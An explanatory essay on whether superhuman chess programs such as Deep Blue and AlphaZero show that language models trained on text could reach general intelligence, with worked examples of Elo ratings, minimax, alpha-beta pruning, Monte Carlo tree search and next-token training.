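# Does superhuman chess show that learning from text could produce general intelligence?

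## The argument from chess to general intelligence

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by calculating far more moves than he could. Today's chess programs beat every human player, and they do not play as people do. Some people conclude that a language model, a program that learns statistical regularities from huge amounts of text, could likewise reach general intelligence by a route that no human mind takes. Critics reply that chess is one small game with fixed rules, and that text leaves out much of what people know, such as how to ride a bicycle.

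Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine's ability to learn and perform well across the wide range of tasks that people can handle. Writers define it differently, which accounts for part of the dispute. A chess engine, by contrast, is a standard example of a narrow system, which is built for one task or a small family of tasks and is useless for anything else.

Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

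1. Computers play chess better than any person.
2. They do so by methods that people do not use and could not carry out.
3. So a machine does not need human methods to reach superhuman performance.
4. So a system that learns correlations from text might reach general intelligence in its own way.

A correlation is a regularity in data, such as two things tending to occur together. By itself it leaves open what causes what.

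According to step 3, a machine need not do something the way a human does. Step 4 also requires that success in one domain extend to many, and that writing contain enough to learn general intelligence from. Chess bears directly only on step 3, because Deep Blue played only chess and did not get its strength from reading prose. Someone could therefore accept step 3 and still reject step 4 by denying either of the other two claims.

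### Matching experts without copying them

The best statement of the optimistic side comes from *The Future of the Professions*, in which Daniel and Richard Susskind (2018) describe the "AI fallacy", the mistake of thinking that a system can match experts only by replicating "the thinking processes of human specialists". They start from a prediction made in the 1980s, that no computer could beat a chess champion, which Deep Blue proved wrong by beating Kasparov. Work on AI and law then meant expert systems, programs that encode what a specialist has explained to the programmer. One such system, from 1988, held the knowledge of Phillip Capper, the leading authority on a British statute about latent damage, and told users whether the statute applied to them. Chess at Kasparov's level seemed impossible to automate this way, because he could have offered a few tips but would then have appealed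 to intuition, which he could not have explained to a programmer.

One counterexample is enough to refute the belief that copying experts is the *only* way. The Susskinds then apply the point to professional judgement, which they say usually solves the problem of uncertainty. They describe a Stanford system that compares a photograph of a skin lesion with 129,450 past cases, more than any dermatologist has seen, and detects cancer as accurately as leading dermatologists.

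The Susskinds, though, are writing about expert tasks, not general intelligence. They break professional jobs down into separate tasks and expect machines to take these over piece by piece, so a thousand unconnected narrow systems would confirm their prediction as well as a single general one. Their point that machines can do without human methods also removes an objection, but it gives no reason to expect that any particular alternative, such as predicting text, will succeed.

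Chess is convenient evidence for the method claim partly because "better" has a number. On the Elo scale of playing strength, the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, then

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

with a win worth 1 point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. Suppose A has 2700 and B has 2500. The exponent is −200/400, or −0.5; 10 to the power −0.5 is about 0.316; and 1/1.316 comes to about 0.76. Over a hundred games A should collect some 76 points, for instance from 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. A gap of 800 points gives 0.99, which leaves the weaker player about one point in a hundred games.

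The rating formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so a rating has meaning relative to the pool of players who produced it. A rating from a list where engines play each other does not translate directly into a human tournament rating. The difference between two ratings, however large, predicts only the results of chess games.

### From one task to many

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) explains why skill at chess suggests wider ability in a person but not in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with a general capacity for learning, which they could have used to learn something else. This may be why the leap from chess to general intelligence feels natural. A program's skill can instead come from knowledge that its designers put in, or from more practice than any person could manage. With unlimited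 amounts of either, Chollet writes, experimenters can give a program as much skill at a task as they like. The general intelligence behind a chess program may then be that of the researchers who made it.

People have long complained that replies of this sort move the goalposts. Pamela McCorduck, an early chronicler of the field, noticed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, critics said it wasn't thinking, a pattern called the "AI effect". Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, blames it on a habit of measuring all intelligence against human intelligence, so that every difference in a machine looks like a defect. Chollet thinks the complaint about moving goalposts confuses the process of acquiring skills with the resulting skills. Krašovec has a fair point against anyone who denies that a program is intelligent merely because it lacks self-awareness. But his working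 definition requires only autonomous decisions that suit the environment, which a program could make within a single board game, so calling a program intelligent in this sense doesn't show that its abilities are broad.

A widely used scheme of AGI levels by Morris and colleagues usefully separates strength from breadth. It measures strength against skilled adults: "competent" is the 50th percentile, "expert" the 90th, "virtuoso" the 99th, and "superhuman" is better than everyone. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) classifies AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as "Virtuoso Narrow AI". *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) instead rates it superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else. AlphaGo is narrow under either rating, so the disagreement about its strength doesn't affect the claim about breadth.

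Getting better at chess need not bring a system closer to general intelligence. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists the contrary assumption as the first of four fallacies about AI, and recalls that commentators hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy". His brother Stuart, an engineer, likened it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards landing on the moon. The criticism is easier to defend for chess than for another of Mitchell's examples, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which some admirers also called a step towards general intelligence. Later models of the same type took on many kinds of task, while chess engines continued to play only chess.

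Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman performance in some areas with errors that few people would make. They therefore argue that excellent results on one type of task do not justify assuming broad ability, and that a blunder on an easy task does not on its own prove that broad ability is missing.

### What a language model learns from

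The claim about text depends on how a language model learns. The model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its first training task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given the words "She filled the kettle to make a cup of", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. With invented figures, these might be 0.80 for "tea", 0.15 for "coffee", 0.02 for "cocoa" and 0.03 for all the rest together. The training program then checks which word came next in the original text and computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. The penalty is 0.22 if the word was "tea" and 1.90 if it was "coffee". The program adjusts the model's numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. To produce text, the model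 picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and predicts again.

The model learns the word "kettle" only from the words that appear around it, without ever being shown a kettle. People mean this when they say that language models learn correlations. But good prediction can require more than knowing which words occur together. To put a high probability on "408" after "17 × 24 =", a network must either have stored that product or have some way of working it out, and there are far too many products to store.

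According to Musser's September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, grants that a language model trains on one specific task, just as a chess engine does. But he holds that predicting words is special because it requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. If he is right, learning from text would itself produce broad ability, and the argument would not need the analogy with chess. Human beings are poor support for the idea, since people who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning, but only evidence from the models can settle whether that is true.

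Knowing that a model was trained to predict text doesn't prove the sceptics right either. A Law Gazette review of Richard Susskind's later book *How to Think About AI* suggests that many lawyers may be using a scrap of technical knowledge, that generative AI is a "glorified text-prediction engine", to reach the conclusion they wanted anyway. That description may be accurate, but it leaves open what a network has to learn in order to predict text well.

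Developers usually then train the model further with reinforcement learning, which means learning by acting and adjusting to a reward. The model writes complete answers, and human raters or automatic checks score them, for example by testing whether a computer program runs or a sum is correct. The training program then makes the token sequences that scored well more probable. Unlike next-token prediction, which favours agreement with existing text, reinforcement learning favours whatever earns the reward, which can include steps nobody has ever written down. A chess program that improves by playing against copies of itself also learns by reinforcement.

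This complicates the claim that learning from text could produce general intelligence. Strictly speaking, text-only training uses only writing as data, with no images, actions or rewards. Once a model has been trained with rewards, its successes no longer show what a model can learn from text alone.

### Fjelland's case against AGI

Ragnar Fjelland (2020), of the University of Bergen, combines most of these arguments in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*. He concludes that AGI is impossible in principle, because computers have no body, do not grow up and belong to no culture. He starts from Hubert Dreyfus's argument that programmers cannot write much of human knowledge into a program because it is tacit, meaning that people use it but cannot fully put it into words. Michael Polanyi's example is riding a bicycle. Fjelland then considers Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing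 system Watson and AlphaGo. He discusses Deep Blue only briefly, classing it as narrow AI. AlphaGo is harder for him to dismiss, because it learned from examples what expert players cannot state. He concedes that computers can handle this sort of tacit knowledge, but only within an idealised world of science and mathematics. On Big Data, the search for correlations in huge data sets, he objects that finding causes requires intervening in the world.

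Fjelland disputes neither step 1 nor step 2 of the numbered argument. His objections concern breadth and learning from data alone. The paper relies heavily, and probably too heavily, on the word "human-like". Because human intelligence is general, Fjelland treats AGI as human-like AI, and he concludes that computers outside the world will never acquire *human-like* intelligence. A defender of the chess argument could accept that conclusion and keep the argument, which proposed a non-human route from the start. The paper also predates the models now under discussion. Fjelland tested machine conversation by chatting with Mitsuku, a prize-winning chatbot that was not a language model, and its confused answers are weak evidence about systems that learn from large amounts of text.

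### Which general intelligence?

Whether a system counts as generally intelligent depends on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey from two decades ago that found more than seventy definitions of intelligence, and notes that the same system can pass one test for AGI and fail another.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by DeepMind's safety researchers, uses a standard called Exceptional AGI, which requires a system to at least match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Because the tasks are non-physical, this standard excludes bicycle riding and the other most obvious examples of things that text fails to convey. Surveys of experts have often asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives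 the usual meaning as machines that can practise most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. That is a much easier standard than the 99th percentile, but it includes manual skill, since nurses, cooks and electricians have professions too.

Both of those definitions are based on results. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the underlying principle that a system's performance and capabilities matter, not the process behind them. Anyone who accepts this principle has accepted the method claim before considering the evidence from chess.

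Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. A program that needed millions of practice games therefore gets less credit than a person who plays equally well after a few thousand. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, similarly says that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would still learn better than they do. By this standard, a language model that matched people at every task on a list could still fall short if it had to read most of the internet to do so.

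## Deep Blue: beating the world champion by search

Researchers picked chess as a test of whether a machine could think long before anyone argued over definitions of AGI. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), by Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, described how a computer could play the game. Shannon admitted that a chess program might have no practical use, but hoped it would be a "wedge" for attacking more important problems. He listed eight kinds of machine that might follow, including ones to design electrical filters, route telephone calls, translate languages, orchestrate a melody and carry out logical deduction. Chess was a good place to start because its moves and goal are sharply defined and people generally believe that playing well takes thought. A machine that played well would force them to "admit the possibility of a mechanized thinking"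 or to narrow what they meant by thinking.

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote an early chess program called NSS, suggested in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, forty years after that prediction.

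Their hope makes sense if a machine has to think somewhat as people do in order to play well. Shannon did not assume this. Forty-seven years before Deep Blue's victory, he advised against designing the strategy "in our own image" and wanted to suit it to the computer, which was fast and accurate but poor at analysis and recognition. A machine that wins in its own way may reveal little about how people think, which weakens the case for using chess to study the mind.

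### Scoring a position

In principle, a program could play perfect chess by following every possible line of play to the end of the game, then working backwards to find the best first move. Shannon calculated that this would take far too long. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves by each side gives about 10^120. A machine that checked one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

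Programs therefore stop early and estimate who is ahead using an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. Positive numbers favour White. Shannon's example gives a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. It subtracts half a point for each pawn with certain weaknesses, such as having no neighbouring pawn to protect it, and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available. The final number is White's total minus Black's.

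Suppose White has a rook where Black has a bishop, and White also has one more weak pawn and five more legal moves. The score is 5 − 3 − 0.5 + 0.5, or +2. The king counts for 200, more than everything else combined, so no gain of material can outweigh checkmate. Shannon described the half point per weak pawn and the tenth of a point per legal move as his rough estimates.

A score like this can mislead in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured Black's queen and Black is about to capture White's, a program that stopped there would credit White with a nine-point lead that disappears on the next move. Shannon proposed following captures and other forcing moves until the position settled down before applying the formula.

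### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Once the program has scores for the positions it can reach, it chooses a move by a rule called minimax. White wants a high score and Black a low one, so the program assumes that Black will answer each White move with the reply that leads to the lowest score. It then picks the White move for which that lowest score is highest.

In the following example, with invented scores, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each.

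| White's move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Score after reply 3 | Score if Black replies best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +5 | +4 | +3 |
| B | +1 | +8 | +9 | +1 |
| C | +6 | +2 | +7 | +2 |

White should play A, which guarantees at least +3. Move B could lead to +9, but only if Black blundered. To look further ahead, the program applies the same rule backward from the last positions, taking the minimum score when it is Black's move and the maximum when it is White's.

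The program can find move A by examining only six of the nine positions. It first examines all three replies to A, which show that White can be sure of +3. The first reply to B scores +1. Black could choose that reply, so B is worth at most +1, and the program skips the other two replies because they cannot make B better than A. The first reply to C scores +6, so C could still be better than A. The second scores +2, which rules C out, and the program skips the third.

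Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning. Alpha is the score that White can already guarantee, here +3. In deeper searches the program also tracks beta, the score to which Black can already hold White, and abandons a branch as soon as alpha reaches or exceeds beta. Newell and Simon, John McCarthy, Arthur Samuel and Alexander Brudno invented the method independently, according to the Chess Programming Wiki.

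The saving depends on looking at good moves early. If the program had started with B, then C, then A, it would have had to score all nine positions. If every position offers b moves and the search looks d half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one side), plain minimax scores b^d final positions. With perfect ordering and an even d, alpha-beta scores only 2b^(d/2) − 1. In the small example, that is five positions instead of nine, and the gap grows quickly as the search gets deeper.

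Shannon still expected exhaustive search to be slow and weak. He estimated that looking three moves ahead for each side would take about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes even at a microsecond each. He and other early programmers preferred a selective program, which would pursue only promising moves, as people do. By the 1970s, however, faster processors and better algorithms had made exhaustive search stronger than selective search, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon* page. Most modern engines combine exhaustive search with some selection.

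### The machine that beat Kasparov

Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu built Deep Blue at IBM with 480 special-purpose chips that generated chess moves and scored positions. Its evaluation function had about 8,000 features, and the team set most of the weights by hand. For the opening, Deep Blue used a book of about 4,000 positions that grandmasters helped prepare, supplemented by statistics from about 700,000 master games. It typically searched about twelve half-moves ahead, and much further in lines with many checks and captures.

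Schaeffer (2001) writes in *A Gamut of Games* that Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and Kasparov examined two. In three minutes, a typical allowance for one tournament move, Deep Blue would examine 36 billion positions and Kasparov would examine 360.

Even at this speed, Deep Blue needed pruning to search deeply. With 30 legal moves in each position, a plain minimax search twelve half-moves deep has to score about 5 × 10^17 final positions, which would take 84 years at 200 million a second. Alpha-beta pruning with perfect move ordering has to score only about 1.5 billion, which would take roughly seven seconds. No program orders its moves perfectly, so the real figure is higher, but Deep Blue's strength still depended heavily on pruning, an idea from the 1950s.

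In May 1997 Deep Blue won two games against Kasparov, lost one and drew three, for a score of 3½ to 2½. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before. By the Elo formula, a player rated about 58 points above the opponent would be expected to score 3½ out of 6, and six games are far too few to establish such a small lead. The match proved that a machine could beat the champion, but the claim that machines are clearly superhuman at chess depends on later engines.

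### How grandmasters choose

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud while they chose a move. In one case that Shannon describes, the master considered 44 positions across sixteen lines of play, the longest nine half-moves. Reuben Fine, a leading American master, said it was pure fantasy that masters foresee nearly everything. He recommended noting the main consequences for two moves and calculating further only where the moves were forced.

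Masters can look at so little because they recognise familiar situations. Shannon thought they knew hundreds or perhaps thousands of these, such as the typical sacrifice of a knight on the square f7. When a new position resembles one of them, masters know which moves are worth calculating. Shannon believed a program could work this way too, but only if someone first spelled out every such situation exactly, with all its exceptions. A person can pick up the general idea from one or two examples.

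Deep Blue's search was therefore very unlike a grandmaster's thinking, which supports the claim that machines can win by methods people do not use. But the machine also relied on a good deal of human chess knowledge, which made it less alien than its speed suggests. People chose the features in its evaluation function, set most of the weights, and supplied its openings.

### Winning and understanding

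Shannon listed some advantages of a chess machine that have little to do with insight: it calculates fast, makes no slips, does not get lazy and play on instinct, and does not grow careless when winning or despondent when losing. An opponent with these qualities could beat a stronger thinker who occasionally blunders.

Stockfish, a free chess engine, shows that a program can be very good at winning chess games without a matching understanding of the game. An online forum post, *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, puts its rating at 3700, against a human record of 2882, although engine ratings come from a separate pool of players. The post also gives a position that Stockfish gets wrong. White has extra pieces but cannot break through Black's defences, an arrangement that chess players call a fortress. However White moves the rooks, Black never has to capture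 them and can keep moving the king, so the game is a draw. Stockfish evaluates the position as clearly winning for White.

Minimax explains how this kind of mistake can happen. Suppose an evaluation function gives White +10 for two extra rooks. As long as White keeps them and nothing else changes, every position at the end of the search scores about +10, and so does the starting position. Searching ten half-moves deeper gives the same result. The score changes only once the search reaches the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A person can rule out all the continuations at once by reasoning that White has no way in, whatever the order of the moves. Stockfish's evaluation is more refined than a count of pieces, but the post similarly attributes the mistake to Stockfish's reliance on deep search at the expense of long-term judgement.

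A constructed position and one player's recollection of a puzzle don't show how often such errors occur. A commenter on the post gives a plausible reason why they persist. Stockfish's developers accept a change only after testing it in many games between versions of the engine, and in the past, detecting fortresses hasn't added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. The commenter thinks it would be fairly easy to make a version that handled fortresses but was slightly weaker overall, which would mean that an engine could understand more about chess and still win less.

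A critic can therefore find a position that Stockfish misjudges without finding a way to beat it. Stockfish's results also do not show that it grasps what a beginner can see in a fortress. The post's author concludes more broadly that AI could defeat humanity in a struggle for control without being better at everything. That would follow only if the AI's weaknesses mattered as little in such a struggle as fortresses do in chess, which no chess result can establish.

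### Is a first step evidence?

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who named the first-step fallacy, objected in the 1960s that AI researchers were treating limited early success as a reason to expect that they would reach their final goal. Hubert Dreyfus, who developed the idea, pointed out that calling something a first step already assumes that the path leads to the goal. For example, someone who has climbed a hill has no reason to think that they will reach the sky if they keep going.

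The first of Mitchell's four fallacies, that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, is a version of the same mistake. Another is that the same things must be hard or easy for both people and machines. Newell, Shaw and Simon's hopes for chess seem to have depended on a similar belief, that because chess is hard for people, a machine that mastered it would have the abilities that make people intelligent. Fjelland states the objection most bluntly: "Advances in ANI are not advances in AGI" (ANI is artificial narrow intelligence).

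IBM later provided a good example of the fallacy with Watson, the system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson could draw on 200 million pages of information, and the quiz covered far more subjects than chess does. Soon afterward, IBM announced that it would apply Watson to medicine. The idea was that a machine with access to all the medical literature should diagnose better than any doctor. According to Fjelland, some of the resulting projects closed, others failed spectacularly, and only assistants for routine tasks remained.

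But some first steps are good evidence that more progress is possible. The Wright brothers' first powered flight, in 1903, covered only 120 feet, but it gave people reason to expect longer flights because the same wings and controls would work over greater distances. Climbing a tree is no evidence about reaching the moon because climbing stops working at the top. Fjelland's statement is too sweeping because a narrow success can also be an advance towards general intelligence if it comes from a general method.

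Deep Blue's chips could generate only chess moves, its 8,000 features described only chess positions, and its opening book was useless for anything else. Minimax and alpha-beta are more general. They apply to any game in which two players take turns, both can see everything, and a program can list the legal moves. Card games don't qualify, because each player's hand is hidden. Other forms of search, which don't involve an opponent, help with problems such as planning routes and proving theorems.

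Even among board games, the method had limits. McCarthy remarked that chess programs "rely on the limited effective branching of the chess move tree", meaning that relatively few continuations need attention. Go typically offers well over 200 legal moves per turn, so the number of continuations grows much faster. Go positions are also difficult to score by formula. Fjelland notes that expert players often relied on intuition and could say only that a position had "good shape", which gives a programmer little to put in a formula. Programs such as AlphaZero later avoided this problem by learning to evaluate positions themselves.

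Most of what people do lacks the conditions that make game search possible. A doctor treating a patient with chest pain has no complete list of possible actions, cannot be certain what a treatment will do, and may have to weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one with no agreed way to score them. Someone would have to supply the actions, their outcomes and a scoring method before minimax could be used.

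Shannon hoped that chess would open the way to other problems, and we can check that hope against his list of future machines. Search did prove useful for logical deduction and circuit design, where a program can generate possibilities and test them exactly. Machine translation, however, became good only when researchers trained neural networks on large collections of translated text, a method not derived from minimax.

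The first-step objection therefore holds against treating Deep Blue as evidence for general intelligence. Deep Blue's search method was general enough that it would probably have worked for some other games, but people would have had to write a new evaluation function for each one.

In 1950, Shannon had already written that the chief weakness of his proposed chess machine was that it would not learn from its mistakes, so only a better program could improve its play. He suggested adding a higher-level program that would adjust the weights in the evaluation function according to the results of its games, but he did not think the methods proposed so far were very practical.

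## AlphaZero: learning chess and Go from self-play

In the decades after Shannon's paper, programmers built chess programs that learned from their own games. Some reached master strength, but they all relied on alpha-beta search, and most used features that people had designed. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, used neither. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess but no piece values, opening book or human games. It began by playing random moves and improved by playing against itself.

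The method came from the company's work on Go. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, had first learned from human games. AlphaGo Zero learned without them, and AlphaZero extended this approach to chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess.

### Network and search

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and a value between −1 and +1. The probabilities are a first guess at which moves to examine. The value estimates the result for the player to move, where +1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss. Before training, the network's adjustable numbers are random, so both outputs are useless.

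Monte Carlo tree search then uses these outputs to choose a move. Unlike Deep Blue's search, it builds a tree one position at a time, mostly where the moves look promising. Each round, or simulation, starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the value to update its statistics for every move on the path.

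At each step down the tree, the program takes the move with the highest score. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), give the formula for AlphaGo Zero:

score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions that simulations have reached through this move. P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have already tried it, and "total visits" is the sum of N over all the moves in the position. The constant c sets how much the program explores. The second term gives a large bonus to a move with a high probability and few visits. This bonus shrinks as the move gets more visits, so in the long run the choice depends on Q.

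### One position through a full cycle

Suppose White has three legal moves, c is 1, and the search has run 16 simulations. The statistics below are invented, and all values are from White's side.

| Move | Probability P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 10 | +0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.30 | 5 | +0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

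The square root of 16 is 4, so A's bonus is 0.60 × 4/11, or 0.22. The next simulation follows B, even though the network gave A twice the probability. If that simulation reaches a new position that the network values at +0.60, B's average rises to (5 × 0.30 + 0.60)/6, or +0.35.

In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move. Suppose 200 of them visit move A, 560 visit B and 40 visit C. Dividing by 800 gives search probabilities of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The program picks its move at random with these probabilities, so its games cover more than one line of play. It then searches for Black's move with the same network, and play continues until the game ends. If White wins, the program stores the original position with the three search probabilities and the result, +1.

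These stored figures are the targets for training. The program measures how far the network's outputs were from them with a loss function:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π ln p + k‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game and v is the value the network predicted. For each move, π is the search probability and p is the network's probability, and Σ sums over all moves. The last term penalises large values of θ, the network's adjustable numbers, to stop the network from fitting its examples too closely.

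If the network's value was +0.10, the first term is 0.90², or 0.81. The second is 0.25 × 0.51 + 0.70 × 1.20 + 0.05 × 2.30, or about 1.09. Leaving out the last term, the loss is 1.90. The training program adjusts the network slightly to reduce this loss, and does the same for many other positions. If the network later gives the moves probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 and the position a value of +0.20, the loss falls to 1.57. The search then looks at B sooner in similar positions.

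The second term is the same kind of penalty used to train a language model to predict the next token. A language model's target is the word that a person wrote, whereas AlphaZero's target comes from its own search. Since the search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, imitating it makes the network stronger, and a stronger network improves the search. Search also made AlphaGo Zero much stronger during play, with an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,055 when the network alone played its most probable move.

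AlphaZero can learn by playing against itself, even starting from random moves, because the rules determine who won each game. The network can learn from these results which positions near the end are winning, and then use that knowledge to judge earlier positions. A single result can be misleading, because White may have won only because Black blundered later, but such accidents tend to cancel out over millions of games.

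### The matches with Stockfish

In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues used one algorithm and one network design for all three games, but trained a separate network for each. Training for chess took about nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's specialised processors generating the games. After four hours, AlphaZero first outperformed Stockfish, which at the time was a conventional engine with a hand-built evaluation function.

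AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours of training, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the first report on the system. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play as many.

In the main match of 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the other 839. Its score of 574.5 out of 1,000 corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points. Deep Blue's score against Kasparov implied a similar lead, but six games give a far less reliable estimate. AlphaZero also won 91.2% of its games against the champion shogi program Elmo, and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero.

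The match in the 2017 report had only 100 games, with a fixed minute for each move. The 2018 match allowed three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, which is closer to normal tournament play. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book, both by a large margin. Both programs had 44 ordinary processor cores, but AlphaZero also had four specialised chips, which Stockfish could not have used. The result therefore doesn't show exactly how much of the lead came from the method.

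AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it examined about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish did. In one game, its search considered moving a pawn to c6, but after more simulations it chose the pawn move d5 instead.

AlphaZero's search may also help because it averages the neural network's evaluations over many positions, which cancels some of their errors. Minimax selects the highest or lowest value at each step, so it can carry the largest error back to the choice of move.

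Silver and colleagues call this selective search "arguably a more humanlike approach", of the kind Shannon had in mind. It is more humanlike than Stockfish's search, but nobody could play chess by carrying out AlphaZero's procedure. Schaeffer estimated that Kasparov examined two positions a second, and AlphaZero examined 30,000 times as many.

### A general method, a narrow player

AlphaZero needs only the rules of a new board game, a way to represent the board and moves, and another round of training, whereas Deep Blue's approach needs a hand-written evaluation function. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong. This makes AlphaZero a better candidate than Deep Blue for a first step towards broader intelligence.

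The trained program, however, is as narrow as its predecessors. The psychologist James McClelland, in *Could the AI of our dreams ever become reality?*, points out that a copy of AlphaZero that can beat everyone at chess has no knowledge of anything else. It cannot explain its moves or take advice, and it learns only by playing millions of games, which is inefficient by Chollet's standard. Silver and colleagues claim only progress toward a system that could learn to master any game.

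### What human games contributed to AlphaGo

For AlphaGo, DeepMind trained one network to imitate expert players by predicting their moves, then improved it with reinforcement learning. It trained a second network to predict the winner, using games that the program played against itself.

The researchers who built AlphaGo Zero also trained a network of the same design on a database of human games, to see how well imitation would work. This network learned to predict 60.4% of the experts' moves. It predicted both human moves and the winners of human games better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network beat it at Go within its first 24 hours of training.

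But starting from human games did not limit a program to human level. AlphaGo Master learned first from human games and then from self-play, and it beat top professionals 60–0 in online games. AlphaGo Zero later beat Master 89–11, but that does not prove that the human games hurt Master, because Master also used hand-designed features that AlphaGo Zero lacked. Developers train today's language models in the same order as Master, first by imitation and then with rewards.

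### Does text supply what self-play needs?

AlphaZero's success depended on exact rules, a perfect simulator, an unambiguous reward and practically unlimited practice. Text-only training lacks most of these.

A model can read the exact rules of chess, arithmetic or a programming language, along with many examples of people applying them. But no text can supply complete rules for work such as a doctor's, because none exist.

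A simulator is harder to get from text. AlphaZero could try any legal move and see exactly which position resulted. A game record shows only the moves the players made, perhaps with an annotator's remarks about a few others, so a reader who wonders about a different move has to work out the consequences. A language model could do this too, by predicting a description of what would happen, but nothing in the text would correct a wrong prediction. Search can work without perfect rules, since DeepMind's later program MuZero searched using a model of each game that it had learned itself. But it learned that model by playing in environments that enforced the real rules.

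Text also contains plenty of verdicts, such as game results, exam marks and reviews, but next-token training doesn't treat them as rewards. If a player blundered and lost, training still teaches the model to predict the blunder. The model may well learn that the move was bad, since annotators often point this out, but the training doesn't reward it for choosing a better one.

AlphaZero could always get more practice by playing another game, while a collection of text has a fixed size. Its games also became harder as it improved, because it played against itself, whereas the games in an amateur archive stay at the same level however much the learner improves.

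AlphaZero is good evidence that a machine can surpass people without copying them. But it used a simulator and a reward that text-only training lacks, so the analogy between superhuman chess and learning from text fails in an important respect.

### Sutton and Silver on experience

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, think this difference will decide the future of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed seventy years of research and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computing power work best in the long run. Researchers keep building in their own knowledge because it helps in the short run and they cannot count on getting much more computing power before a project ends. But Sutton argues that building in "how we think we think" fails in the long run.

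AlphaZero fits this lesson well because it replaced hand-built knowledge with learning. Language models arguably fit it too, since nobody writes the rules of grammar into them and they improve with more computation. The essay therefore does not settle whether a machine should learn from human writing or from its own experience.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) write that training on human data has enabled language models to handle a wide range of tasks, and that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. But they think imitation alone is unlikely to produce superhuman ability in many important fields. They expect developers to use up most of the high-quality data soon, and note that this data can't contain theorems or scientific discoveries that people haven't yet made. They suggest that a system trained to reason like people of 5,000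 years ago might have explained a physical problem through spirits, and that only interaction with the world could have corrected this explanation.

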